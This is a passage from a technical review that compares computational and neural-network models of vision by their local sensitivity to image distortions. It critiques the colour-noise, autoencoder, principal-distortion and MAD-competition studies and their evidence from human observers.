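Zhou and colleagues computed the two most informative colour changes at each of the 25 colours and compared the models with MacAdam's measurements. Neither model was better everywhere. The Poisson model tended to get the orientation of the ellipses wrong among greens and yellows, and the Gaussian model among purples and reds. They therefore built a hybrid in which the noise of cone type i has the standard deviation

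σᵢ = σ + c√μᵢ

where μᵢ is the average response and σ and c are constants. With c = 0 the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, and with σ = 0 its variance is proportional to the response, as in the Poisson model. The hybrid's ellipses came closer to the measured ones than those of either original.

This is a good example of how comparing models can lead to a better one, but the evidence for the hybrid is weak. The experiment relied on one person's colour matches from 1942 and used them both to find the errors and to judge the correction. Both original models are special cases of the hybrid, so a good choice of σ and c can hardly make the fit worse. Testing the hybrid on a new observer would take only 25 trials, or about three minutes.

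Results from one person may also not hold for others. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, the orientation of the ellipses varied considerably between people in one part of the colour plane. The paper's discussion also rules out models that combine the cone responses linearly into three channels and add independent noise to each. In a plane whose coordinates are linear in the cone responses, such models predict ellipses with the same orientation at every colour, but the orientation of the measured ellipses changes from one colour to another. The Poisson, Gaussian and hybrid models are all of this kind, so the hybrid can be the best of the three and still describe human colour vision incorrectly.

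### Two autoencoders and two observers

The second application did include a new experiment on people. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from the outputs of a hidden layer. Zhou and colleagues trained two, each with one hidden layer, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained one with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training error and pushes many weights to zero. They trained the other with an L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights and favours many small weights. They regarded the average reconstruction errors, 0.017 with L1 and 0.012 with L2, as similar.

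The matrices of both hidden layers lacked full rank, so the experimenters searched among the distortions that one network ignored. They did this for 200 digits and, for each digit, asked two participants which of the two distortions was more noticeable. One participant's answers favoured the L1 network on 78 percent of the digits and the other's on 80 percent, far more than guessing would produce. The network with the lower reconstruction error therefore matched these two people less well.

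The result is clear for these two networks, but it is much weaker evidence about the two penalties. There was only one network of each kind, and D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 show how much networks can differ when only the random seed changes. A weaker or stronger penalty might also have changed the outcome.

A win for the L1 network means that people found the distortion it missed harder to see than the one the L2 network missed. People may well have seen both, in which case both networks missed a visible distortion and the experiment only shows which failure was milder. Measuring people's detection threshold for each distortion would show whether they could see both, but it would take many more trials.

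An earlier project summary, *Comparing models of neural representation based on their metric tensors* (2023), lists a third comparison, between networks with and without adversarial training. The published paper omits it, so its only human evidence about neural networks comes from two small autoencoders and simple grey digits.

### Why the winner can change from image to image

A nonlinear model has a different Jacobian at each base image, and human sensitivity also changes with the image, so a model can match people well around one image and badly around another. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which images have only two input values. One model is the better match for most base images, but the other is better throughout part of the space.

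To choose an overall winner, they count the base images at which each model wins. This count weights narrow and clear wins equally, and it depends on which images the experimenter includes. For example, a set of colours with more greens and yellows would probably have favoured the Gaussian model, and one with more purples and reds the Poisson model.

For finding systematic failures, knowing where a model loses is more useful than knowing how often. The Poisson model's errors cluster among greens and yellows, which suggested a specific change to the noise. The autoencoder percentages don't provide such a clue. The L1 network lost on about a fifth of the digits, but finding a systematic weakness would require knowing what those digits have in common.

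## Many models at once: principal distortions of four models of early vision

Zhou and colleagues' method compares two models, or one model with the average of several others. Comparing a longer list of models requires repeating it for every pair, and each repetition produces different distortions, so the results do not share a scale. Feather and colleagues instead look for one pair of distortions that spreads all the models as far apart as possible. They call these the principal distortions, by analogy with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of data varies most.

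### One number for each model

For two models A and B, the generalized eigen-distortions are the distortions u and v that maximise

|log(d_A(u)/d_B(u)) − log(d_A(v)/d_B(v))|

Each fraction here combines both models. Regrouping the same four sensitivities gives an equal quantity in which each fraction belongs to one model:

m(A, B) = |log(d_A(u)/d_A(v)) − log(d_B(u)/d_B(v))|

The first term is A's log sensitivity ratio and the second is B's. A log ratio of 0 means a model is equally sensitive to u and v, and a positive one means it is more sensitive to u. Each model's log ratio is its position on a number line, and m is the distance between two models' positions. Any number of models can be placed on the same line.

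The overall scale of a model's sensitivities, which depends on the assumed noise, doesn't affect m because it changes d_A(u) and d_A(v) by the same factor. Doubling the length of u shifts m by log 2 in the same direction for every model, so the distances between models stay the same.

m is a pseudometric. Like distances on a line, it is symmetric, never negative, and obeys the triangle inequality. But a true metric is zero only between identical objects, while m is also zero between two different matrices if one is a multiple of the other. It is also zero when two models differ only in directions that u and v leave out, so the choice of u and v determines which differences m can detect. For example, if u changes only the first value and v only the third, the hypothetical models A and B both have a log ratio of log 10, or 2.303, so m is 0 even though the models differ in their sensitivity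 to the second value.

### Choosing the most informative pair

Feather and colleagues choose the u and v that maximise the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of models. This is the same as maximising the variance of the log ratios. If r₁, …, r_N are the log ratios of N models and r̄ is their average, the principal distortions maximise

(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_N − r̄)²

We can see this with three models by adding a model C, with I = diag(100, 25, 1), to the earlier example. C has the same eigen-distortions as A and B, so eigen-distortions cannot distinguish any of the three. Suppose u changes only the second value and v changes only the first.

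| Model | Sensitivity to u | Sensitivity to v | Log sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | −0.105 |
| C | 5 | 10 | −0.693 |
| B | 2 | 10 | −1.609 |

No other pair spreads the three models further apart. Mixing some of the first or third value into u, or some of the second into v, would bring the models closer together. Changing the third value instead of the first in v works equally well, because it raises all three log ratios by 2.303 and so leaves the distances between the models unchanged.

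Two detection thresholds are enough to place a human observer on the same line. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the threshold, so someone who can just detect a change of 0.1 in the first value and 0.2 in the second has a log ratio of log(0.1/0.2) = −0.693, the same as C.

Maximising the variance does not ensure that all the models are separated from one another. For a given range, the variance is largest when half the models are at each end. Four models at −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a variance of 1, while four evenly spaced models between −1 and 1 have a variance of only 0.56. Two quite different models can therefore have the same position. Feather and colleagues mention other objectives, such as the sum of a different power of the distances, but leave them to future work.

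### The search in steps

For two models, an eigenvalue calculation gives the exact answer. For more, Feather and colleagues start with two patterns u and v and improve them by gradient ascent, that is, by repeatedly moving in the direction in which the variance rises fastest:

1. For each model n, compute I_n u and I_n v. As in power iteration, this does not require storing the matrix.
2. Compute the squared sensitivities d_n²(u) = uᵀI_n u and d_n²(v) = vᵀI_n v, and from them r_n = ½[log d_n²(u) − log d_n²(v)].
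3. Compute g_n = I_n u / d_n²(u) and h_n = I_n v / d_n²(v). These are the gradients of log d_n(u) and log d_n(v).
4. Average r_n, g_n and h_n over the models to get r̄, ḡ and h̄.
5. Add 2η Σ(r_n − r̄)(g_n − ḡ) to u and subtract 2η Σ(r_n − r̄)(h_n − h̄) from v, where η sets the size of the step.
6. Rescale u and v to a fixed length and return to the first step.

The fifth step changes u to make models with above-average log ratios relatively more sensitive to u and the other models relatively less sensitive, which moves the two groups' log ratios apart.

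For example, suppose u starts by changing the first value by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, and v changes only the first value. The log ratios of A, C and B are then −0.06, −0.33 and −0.48, a range of 0.41. After one round with η = 1, u changes the first value by 0.22 and the second by 0.98, and the range grows to 1.13, compared with a maximum possible range of 1.50. v does not change, because all three models are equally sensitive to it.

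For deep networks, Feather and colleagues ran 2,500 rounds per image and gradually reduced the step size. They also kept the patterns weak enough that amplifying them a thousandfold would not push any pixel beyond black or white. Removing this limit made little difference, although it could have forced the patterns to spread over more of the image.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the variance even though a better pair exists elsewhere. Repeating the search from different starting patterns would help detect this.

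A model that does not respond to v at all causes another problem, because its log ratio is infinite. Feather and colleagues suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to I, but the result then depends on the multiple. A multiple of 0.01 gives the model a sensitivity of 0.1 to a distortion of length 1 that previously had no effect, while a multiple of 0.0001 gives it a sensitivity of 0.01. This difference moves the model by 2.3 on the line, which is more than the distance between A and B.

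### Separating LN, LG, LGG and On-Off

Feather and colleagues first applied the method to the four models of early vision that Berardino and colleagues had fitted to human ratings: LN, LG, LGG and On-Off, which Feather and colleagues call LGN. For the photograph they use as an example, the principal distortions gave the models widely different log ratios, plotted on an axis from −6 to 4, where each unit is a factor of 2.7 in relative sensitivity. Two random distortions gave the models similar log ratios.

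Random distortions are a weak baseline, though. A random pattern on a large image contains a little of every eigenvector, so a model's squared sensitivity to it is usually close to the average of the model's eigenvalues. Two random patterns therefore usually give nearly equal sensitivities, and a log ratio close to 0, for any model. The models' own eigen-distortions, or familiar changes such as blur and added noise, would have been a stronger baseline.

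We cannot tell which component of the models causes the separation, because Berardino and his co-authors fitted every model separately, so the models also differ in their filters. The standard deviation of the central area is 0.53 pixels in LN, 1.96 in LG and 0.74 in LGG. LG and LGG may respond differently because LGG also divides by local contrast, or because LG's central area is more than two and a half times as wide. Refitting only the new component while holding the filters fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

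### Comparing the models with people by eye

To let readers compare the models with their own vision, Feather and colleagues made two distorted images for each model, one with each principal distortion. They chose the sizes k_u and k_v so that the model was equally sensitive to both:

k_u d(u) = k_v d(v), with k_u + k_v = 100

If the model's sensitivities are proportional to a person's, the two images should look equally distorted to that person. The table shows the results for the three hypothetical models, assuming that an observer has C's sensitivities and that the effect of a distortion grows in proportion to its size.

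| Pair scaled for | Size of u | Size of v | Effect of u on the observer | Effect of v on the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.6 | 47.4 | 263 | 474 |
| C | 66.7 | 33.3 | 333 | 333 |
| B | 83.3 | 16.7 | 417 | 167 |

Only the pair scaled for C looks balanced. In A's pair v is easier to see, and in B's pair u is.

With the real models, both distortions were visible in the pairs scaled for LN and On-Off. In LG's pair, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible, and in LGG's pair the two were reversed. Feather and colleagues conclude from looking at the images that LN and On-Off are probably closest to human vision, but they did not measure any thresholds.

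They consider this result consistent with the 2017 experiment, in which On-Off did best of the four models. But the agreement does not extend to the other three, since in 2017 LN matched people worst, while LG and LGG both did well. The two results need not contradict each other, because they concern different distortions. A model can have the right sensitivities to the distortions tested here but the wrong ones to the distortions it is most and least sensitive to.

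The visual check is also too crude to rank LN and On-Off. It tests whether both distortions are visible, but the prediction is that they are *equally* visible. The result depends largely on the sizes of the distortions. At a log ratio of 0, both have size 50 and people are likely to see them, whereas at −6 the sizes are 99.75 and 0.25, and people will miss the second unless they are extremely sensitive to it. The check is therefore good evidence against the extreme ratios of LG and LGG on this photograph, but weak evidence for the models in between.

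Feather and colleagues describe a better experiment, in which an observer would see a series of image pairs that vary the relative sizes of the two distortions and say which image in each pair looks more distorted. The pair at which the answers become random gives the observer's log ratio. The experimenter could instead measure the two detection thresholds separately, which would take 240 trials for each observer and photograph with the 2017 procedure.

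No one seems to have published such an experiment yet. *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* (Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, 2025) presents the four models again and still leaves human experiments to future work. A second conference abstract from the same group, *Comparing image representations in terms of sensitivities to local distortions* (2025), applies the method only to deep networks. *MAME* (2025), which uses people's answers to search for images they cannot tell apart, suggests combining that approach with measures of local sensitivity but does not do so.

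### How many distortions do 16 models require?

Feather and colleagues argue that their method greatly reduces the number of distortions to test on people. After testing the first pair, the experimenter discards the models whose log ratios are furthest from the human one, computes new principal distortions for the remaining models, and repeats the process. If each round removes half the models, comparing N models takes 2 log₂ N distortions.

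| Method | Formula | 4 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-distortions of every model | 2N | 8 | 32 |
| Generalized eigen-distortions of every pair | N(N − 1) | 12 | 240 |
| Principal distortions, discarding half each round | 2 log₂ N | 4 | 8 |

The paper gives the number of distortions for the second method as N(N + 1), which would be 272 for 16 models. But 16 models form 120 pairs, and two distortions per pair make 240. All the counts are for a single base image.

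The comparison between 8 and 240 distortions is somewhat unfair, because only one of the methods is allowed to discard models along the way. Zhou and colleagues' method could use a knockout tournament, which for 16 models would take 15 contests and 30 distortions. A tournament has its own risk, since model A may beat B and B may beat C without A beating C.

Each round also may not remove half the models. The preference for two equal groups helps, but a single unusual model can outweigh it. Suppose one pair of distortions puts 15 models together and the last one at a distance R, while another pair forms two groups of eight at a distance r. The variances are about 0.059R² and 0.25r², so the method chooses the first pair whenever R is more than about 2.1 times r. If people resemble the 15, the round removes only one model. In the worst case this happens every time, and the method needs 15 rounds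 and 30 distortions, almost as many as the 32 eigen-distortions. If an observer falls midway between two groups, there is no reason to discard either.

The number of distortions is also a poor measure of an observer's time. Measuring eight thresholds at 120 trials each takes 960 trials. In the pairwise method, the observer only judges which of two distortions is more noticeable, so 960 trials would be enough to repeat all 120 comparisons eight times. The direct comparison that Feather and colleagues propose for their own distortions might also need fewer trials than measuring thresholds. Their method should still save a lot of time when a long list of models falls into groups of similar size, but a thirtyfold saving is the best case.

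### How much two directions leave open

Discarding a model after one round assumes that two distortions say something about its sensitivities in general. For two models whose matrices have full rank, one can calculate how much they say. Let λ₁, …, λ_K be all the generalized eigenvalues of I_A and I_B, where K is the number of input values. The Fisher–Rao distance δ, a standard distance between probability distributions, uses all of them. Between two Gaussian distributions with mean zero and covariance matrices I_A and I_B, it is given by

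δ² = (log λ₁)² + … + (log λ_K)²

Rescaling one model adds the same constant to every log λ. To remove the effect of scale, Feather and colleagues choose the constant that makes the distance smallest, which amounts to subtracting the average. The scale-free distance γ is then

γ² = K · Var(log λ)

Each λ is a ratio of squared sensitivities. At the generalized eigen-distortions, m is therefore half the difference between the largest and smallest log λ, and all K values lie in an interval of width 2m. Two cases give the limits of γ:

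- The variance is smallest if all the values except the two extremes lie at the midpoint. Each extreme is then m away from the average, so γ² = 2m².
- The variance is largest if half the values lie at each end. Every value is then m away from the average, so γ² = Km².

Hence

√2 m ≤ γ ≤ √K m

For A and B, m is 1.50, which limits γ to between 2.13 and 2.61, and γ is 2.46. With only three input values, m determines γ quite closely. But for a colour image with K = 150,528, γ can be anywhere from 1.41m to 388m, a 274-fold range. One pair of models may differ in two directions and agree on the relative sensitivities in all the others, while another pair with the same m differs in all directions.

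These limits are tighter than the paper's limits of 2m/√K and √(2(K − 1)) m, which would allow a range of about 106,000 to 1 for the same image.

With more than two models, m is even less informative about any particular pair, because the principal distortions spread the whole set and need not be the ones on which A and B differ most. A large m still always indicates a real difference, since the lower limit holds. But the upper limit no longer applies, because two models can share a position on the line and still differ greatly elsewhere. A small m therefore doesn't show that two models are alike.

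A later measure by Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), also relies on the two extreme eigenvalues. It equals 1 − e^(−m) at the generalized eigen-distortions, and is 0.78 for A and B. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani point out that such a measure ignores the eigenvalues in between, and their results suggest that this matters. In their layer-matching test, with only the 16 directions in which the images varied most, a version of this measure found the right layer 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent for the Fisher–Rao distance and 12.5 percent for guessing.

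Part of that gap may come from the overall scale, which the Fisher–Rao distance δ includes. When Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani removed the scale from another measure that uses all the eigenvalues, its accuracy fell from 77.5 to 57.1 percent. That is still well above 39.9 percent, but the comparison is not exact because this measure averages the sensitivities over images before comparing them.

Using more distortions would recover some of the missing information. Feather and colleagues outline a version with J distortions, in which the squared distance between two models is J times the variance of log(d_A/d_B) across the distortions. With J = 2, the squared distance is m²/2, so this version selects the same pair as before. Each additional distortion would require measuring one more human threshold per photograph. They have not tested this version on the four models.

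## Principal distortions of object-recognition networks

Feather and colleagues also applied their method to networks that recognise objects in photographs. They wanted to know what kind of distortion separates one network design or training method from another, rather than which model is closest to human vision. They did not have to train any new networks, since the search needs only a trained network and its derivatives.

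Most of the experiments compare AlexNet, a network from 2012 with eight layers of weights, with ResNet50, the much deeper network that D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 times. Feather and colleagues note that both are "not currently state-of-the-art at image recognition or neural prediction". They chose these networks because other researchers had already trained each in several ways, which let them vary the training while keeping the design the same.

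### Thirteen layers as thirteen models

The method can treat each layer of a network as a separate model. Feather and colleagues used seven layers of AlexNet and six of ResNet50, from the first convolution to the last stage before the classification layer. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, all from different classes, they ran 2,500 steps of gradient ascent to find the two distortions that maximise the variance of the 13 log sensitivity ratios.

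The resulting patterns are too weak to see, so the published pictures show them scaled up to length 20, measured with pixel values that run from 0 to 1. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a pattern of that length changes a typical value by about 5 percent of the full range, or 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The 13 layers are not independent. Each layer of AlexNet computes its output from the layer before, so a distortion that leaves one layer's output unchanged can't affect any later layer. If all the layers of a network end up on the same side, that is evidence about one network, not seven models.

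The exact log ratios are also less informative than they seem. The last ResNet50 layer in the comparison has only 2,048 outputs, so to a first approximation at least 148,480 of the 150,528 independent directions have no effect on it. Such a direction would make the layer's log ratio infinite, so the search has no maximum to reach, and where it stops depends on the number and size of its steps. Feather and colleagues report that this caused no problems in practice. Still, the difference between a log ratio of 5 and one of 8 may come from the search as much as from the network. The sign of a layer's log ratio and the location of the patterns in the photograph are more reliable.

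### Textured regions and smooth regions

The principal distortions separated the late layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, whose log ratios consistently fell on opposite sides of zero. The early layers of the two networks had similar log ratios.

AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to the distortion that fell mainly on parts of the photograph with strong contrast or fine detail, often the main object, while ResNet50 was relatively more sensitive to the one that fell on smooth parts, such as areas of constant colour. Feather and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this difference.

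A log ratio compares two sensitivities of the same layer, so it measures only relative sensitivity. Suppose one layer has a sensitivity of 10 to a change in a textured region and 5 to a change in a smooth region, and a second layer has sensitivities of 1 and 2 to the same changes. The second layer is relatively more sensitive to the change in the smooth region, but the first is more sensitive to both changes in absolute terms.

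The search maximises the distance between models, so it will separate any set of layers to some extent. But the method doesn't force the layers to divide by network, or the patterns to fall on the same kind of region each time. The search treats each photograph separately, so finding the same contrast across 100 photographs is good evidence of a systematic difference.

### Checks with new networks and altered images

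The contrast between one AlexNet and one ResNet50 could have come from the random seed, like the differences between D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50. Feather and colleagues therefore repeated the search on 72 photographs, using three copies of each network trained from different random starting weights. The layers again divided by architecture regardless of seed, and the patterns looked similar. Three copies are few, but differences due only to the seed would be unlikely to divide all six networks by architecture.

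Another possible explanation is that AlexNet is more sensitive to changes in objects and ResNet50 to changes in backgrounds. Photographers often leave the background out of focus, so detail tends to appear on objects. To separate the effects of detail and objects, Feather and colleagues used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories with masks that mark the main object. They took eight photographs from each category and made two versions of each, one with the background blurred and one with the object blurred. They then computed new distortions and measured how strong each was inside the mask.

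In the original photographs, AlexNet's distortion was only slightly stronger on the object than ResNet50's. Blurring the background widened this gap, while blurring the object instead weakened AlexNet's distortion there and strengthened ResNet50's. The trend was the same in all nine categories. The distortions therefore follow fine detail and smoothness, wherever these occur in the photograph. This is the best of the checks because it changes the supposed cause and little else.

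Artificial images with texture in the centre and a blank surround, or a blank centre and texture around it, gave the same result. In both cases, AlexNet's distortion fell on the texture and ResNet50's on the blank area, whether the blank area was black or white. This rules out an effect of the image borders or of brightness. When texture filled the whole image, the patterns became hard to interpret, so the finding applies only to images that contain both kinds of region.

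None of these checks identifies which part of the architecture is responsible. AlexNet and ResNet50 differ in depth, the size of their first filters, and how they normalise activity between layers, and only ResNet50 has shortcuts that let signals skip layers. Training networks that differ in only one of these respects would narrow down the cause.

### When a distortion changes the label

Feather and colleagues also tested whether the distortions change the networks' labels. They added each distortion to the 72 unaltered photographs at lengths from 0 to 1 and counted how often each network kept its original label. The AlexNet and ResNet50 distortions each changed labels in their own network but hardly any in the other. The copies with other random seeds behaved similarly. In the plots, the share of labels kept ranges from about 60 to 100 percent, so even the affected network kept its label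 for most photographs.

These distortions are tiny. At length 1, they change a typical input value by about two-thirds of one brightness step. Even if the whole distortion fell on a tenth of the image, values there would typically change by about two steps. No one measured whether people can see this, but they are very unlikely to see a different object. So if a network labels the original photograph correctly and the distorted one differently, the second label is an error.

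The number of changed labels includes photographs that the network had already misclassified, so it is not a count of errors. The test also did not compare the pattern with random noise of the same magnitude. The other network provides a partial comparison, because the same pattern left most of its labels unchanged.

The label changes therefore reveal a real vulnerability, of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. The search is new in that it used only the layers before classification and did not target the labels. The sensitivities it found in those layers also affected the final label. The method is probably weak as an attack, since a distortion computed to change a particular label should need less strength. Saving the distorted photograph in an ordinary file would also round away many of the changes.

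The contrast between textured and smooth regions so far shows only that the networks differ, not that either has a systematic failure. It would be a systematic failure if, for example, ordinary camera noise in a clear sky made ResNet50 misclassify photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. The experiments don't show this, because a calculated pattern can have a much larger effect than random noise in the same place. One could test it by adding equally strong random noise to only the smooth or only the textured regions and comparing the two networks' accuracy.

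It is also unclear which network is closer to human vision. People find noise harder to see in busy areas, so ResNet50's relative sensitivity to smooth regions at least matches the direction of the human bias. Threshold measurements would be needed to tell whether it goes too far, and no one has made them for these distortions. Feather and colleagues list human sensitivity in detailed and empty regions as an open question.

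### Retraining on stylized images

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture to recognize objects, whereas people rely on shape. They showed people and networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the networks tended to identify the object by its texture. To reduce this reliance on texture, they created Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the content of each photograph but replaces its surface detail with an unrelated texture.

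Feather and colleagues compared 26 layers taken from standard versions of AlexNet and ResNet50 and from versions trained on Stylized ImageNet. The distortions again separated the networks by architecture. Both versions of AlexNet were relatively more sensitive to changes in detailed regions, while both versions of ResNet50 were more sensitive to changes in smooth regions.

Training on stylized images could change a network's local geometry and still produce this result, as an example with four hypothetical networks and four input values shows. Networks of design P have sensitivities of 10 to the first value and 1 to the second, and those of design Q have 1 and 10. Standard training gives sensitivities of 3 to the third value and 1 to the fourth, and retraining gives 1 and 3.

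| Network | Log ratio for the first and second values | Log ratio for the third and fourth values |
|---|---|---|
| P, standard | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| P, retrained | 2.30 | −1.10 |
| Q, standard | −2.30 | 1.10 |
| Q, retrained | −2.30 | −1.10 |

The principal distortions change the first and second values because the variance is larger for that pair (5.3) than for the third and fourth (1.2). A standard network and its retrained version have exactly the same log ratio for the first and second values, even though retraining reversed the network's relative sensitivities to the third and fourth.

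The experiment therefore shows only that the search found a larger difference between the architectures than between the training sets. Group size can't explain this. The method favours equal groups, and the 26 layers divide into 14 and 12 by architecture but 13 and 13 by training, so group size would, if anything, slightly favour training. Computing distortions from the standard and retrained ResNet50 alone would test what training on stylized images does to the network, but Feather and colleagues did not report such a test.

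Texture may also have been the wrong thing to correct. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the 2019 experiment because its texture images also contained contours and colour, and because the texture covered the background as well as the object. Participants also chose their answers from icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

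Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83 percent when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28 percent, compared with 62 percent for a ResNet50 with more modern training and 76 percent for people.

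Most of the images were chosen because a ResNet50 was very confident about them, so the percentages may not hold for harder photographs. If the network already depends mainly on the shapes of parts, training it to ignore texture may have changed little. A network can be sensitive to a distortion in a textured region without using texture to recognise the object, because a small change there can also disturb the contours of the object's parts.

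### Adversarial training

Adversarial training had a much larger effect. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2024) first reported in *Comparing the Local Information Geometry of Image Representations* that principal distortions can separate adversarially trained networks from standard ones. In the fuller experiment, Feather and colleagues again compared 26 layers, this time from standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet50. The adversarial training used distortions of length up to 3, which would change a typical input value by about two brightness steps.

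This time the distortions separated the networks by how they were trained. Most layers of the standard networks were relatively more sensitive to a distortion that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were relatively more sensitive to smooth changes of colour, or to shading around edges. Lipshutz and colleagues describe the second pattern as a change in colour contrast across boundaries.

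Standard AlexNet and standard ResNet50, which the first experiment had separated, now fell on the same side. They still differed over textured and smooth regions, but the new distortions did not measure that difference, just as the first two values in the table do not measure the effect of retraining. If the hypothetical networks had sensitivities of 1 and 30 to the last two values after retraining, and 30 and 1 after standard training, the principal distortions would change those values, and designs P and Q would coincide.

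The result shows that adversarial training can alter local geometry more than switching between two quite different architectures does. There was only one adversarially trained copy of each network, but both networks changed in the same way despite their different designs.

Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to distortions overall. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, used derivatives to predict how far random distortions move the representation of a ResNet-50. Adversarial training reduced the predicted squared distance about 2,000-fold, which corresponds to a 45-fold drop in sensitivity. But a uniform drop would not change the log ratios, so the separation that Feather and colleagues found must come from a change in the relative sensitivities to noise and to smooth colour changes.

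Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani found a related effect with a different method. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, using standard training and three kinds of adversarial training. For each class, they averaged the networks' sensitivities over many images and looked for the directions in which the standard and adversarially trained groups differed most. They turned these directions into smooth deformations and applied them to new images and new networks. The deformations separated the standard networks from the three adversarially trained groups with scores of 0.99, 1.22 and 1.14, better than all the control deformations. The score for separating two of the adversarially trained groups from each other was only 0.28.

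Principal distortions are tailored to one photograph, whereas Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used the same directions for every image of a class, so their result is stronger evidence that the change is systematic. However, their images were small, and because they allowed only smooth deformations, the result can't confirm that standard networks are especially sensitive to unstructured noise.

That sensitivity is a weakness of standard networks, since people normally give a photograph the same label when it has a little noise. It is harder to judge whether the sensitivity of adversarially trained networks to colour and shading is a weakness, because people notice such changes too, and colour sometimes matters, for example in telling ripe fruit from unripe. Feather and colleagues report no label changes for these distortions. The experiments in the next section provide a better standard because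 they compare adversarially trained classifiers with human judgements.

In an abstract for the 2025 Cosyne neuroscience conference, Lipshutz and colleagues describe a study of whether architecture or training has more influence on the local geometry of networks trained to be more like human vision. They give no results. Judging by Stylized ImageNet and adversarial training, the answer depends on the kind of training.

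### A grid in a vision transformer

To test newer designs, Feather and colleagues compared EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network from 2019, with ViT-Base, a vision transformer from 2020. They used nine layers of EfficientNet-B0 and fourteen of ViT-Base, the 72 photographs from ImageNet-9, and only 500 steps of gradient ascent. The distortions again separated the networks by architecture, but they did not resemble those for AlexNet and ResNet50. The distortion to which ViT-Base was relatively more sensitive contained a visible grid, with squares the same size as the patches into which ViT-Base divides an image.

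The most effective distortion for ViT-Base tends to repeat every 16 pixels, probably because of how the network divides its input. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies the values in each patch by the same weights. If the weights amplify a change in, say, the top left corner of one patch, they amplify it in all 196. A convolutional network also uses the same weights across the image, but it moves its filters by only a few pixels at a time, so it creates no grid on this scale.

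*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) gives the same explanation for a similar observation. It maps how strongly vision transformers respond to changes at different positions, regardless of what the image shows, and finds that the sensitivity follows the patches. This supports the view that the grid comes from the transformers' design and is not a by-product of the short search. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's deformations also separated small vision transformers from ResNet-18 on new images and new networks, scoring 1.10 compared with 0.43 for the best control, but these deformations are smooth, so they can't show whether a grid was involved.

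The grid is more plausibly a vulnerability than the contrast between textured and smooth regions. The content of a photograph does not depend on where the software cuts it into patches, so a network should not be more sensitive at some positions within a patch than at others. Feather and colleagues also found that the distortions changed or preserved each network's labels as its sensitivities predicted. The weakness is easy to describe and probably affects every image, although so far only calculated patterns have exposed it.

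Patches can also cause errors on images without calculated distortions. In *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), vision-language models, which answer questions about images, counted the cells in coloured grids. Their accuracy fell at regular intervals as the cells grew, because at certain sizes the boundaries between cells disappeared from the representations of the patches. These models responded too little to edges they needed for counting, which is a different failure from ViT-Base's excessive response to an irrelevant pattern. JPEG compression would allow a more direct test on real photographs. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave a faint grid, so shifting that grid relative to the patches would show whether the network's labels depend on the alignment.

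## Images built so that two classifiers disagree, judged by people

Derivatives describe how a model responds very close to one base image. We can learn little from them about how a classifier labels images far from any photograph it was trained on. To compare classifiers on such images, researchers remove the limit on the size of the change and search for images that the classifiers label differently. People then judge those images.

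### Changing one score while holding another fixed

An early version of this idea comes from research on image quality, where a model gives each image a single score. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) compare two such models by changing an image to make one model's score as high as possible while keeping the other's the same. They then start from the same image and make the first score as low as possible, again without changing the other. This produces a pair of images, and swapping the models' roles produces a second pair. If people see a clear difference in quality within a pair, the model whose score stayed the same is wrong, because it rates the two images as equal.

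Wang and Simoncelli illustrate the method with the contrast between a square and its background. One model of contrast takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose the background has a brightness of 20 and the square 40, and the screen can show values from 10 to 100. The method then produces these images:

| Score held fixed | Background | Square | Difference | Difference divided by background |
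|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Difference divided by background | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Difference divided by background | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

If people find that the contrast clearly differs in the top two rows but is about the same in the bottom two, the model that divides by the background is better.

For photographs, a program has to find the images in small steps. If G₁ is the gradient of the score to hold fixed and G₂ the gradient of the score to change, each step follows

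G = G₂ − (G₁ᵀG₂ / G₁ᵀG₁) G₁

which is G₂ without the part that would alter the fixed score. A small correction after each step removes any remaining drift.

The method is closely related to the generalized eigen-distortions. Suppose both scores measure an image's distance from the base image, and the changes are very small. Raising A's score while B's stays fixed then leads to the distortion with the largest ratio of A's sensitivity to B's. Lowering B's score while A's stays fixed leads to the same distortion. The same holds with A and B swapped, so the four images contain only two different distortions. With larger changes, all four can differ.

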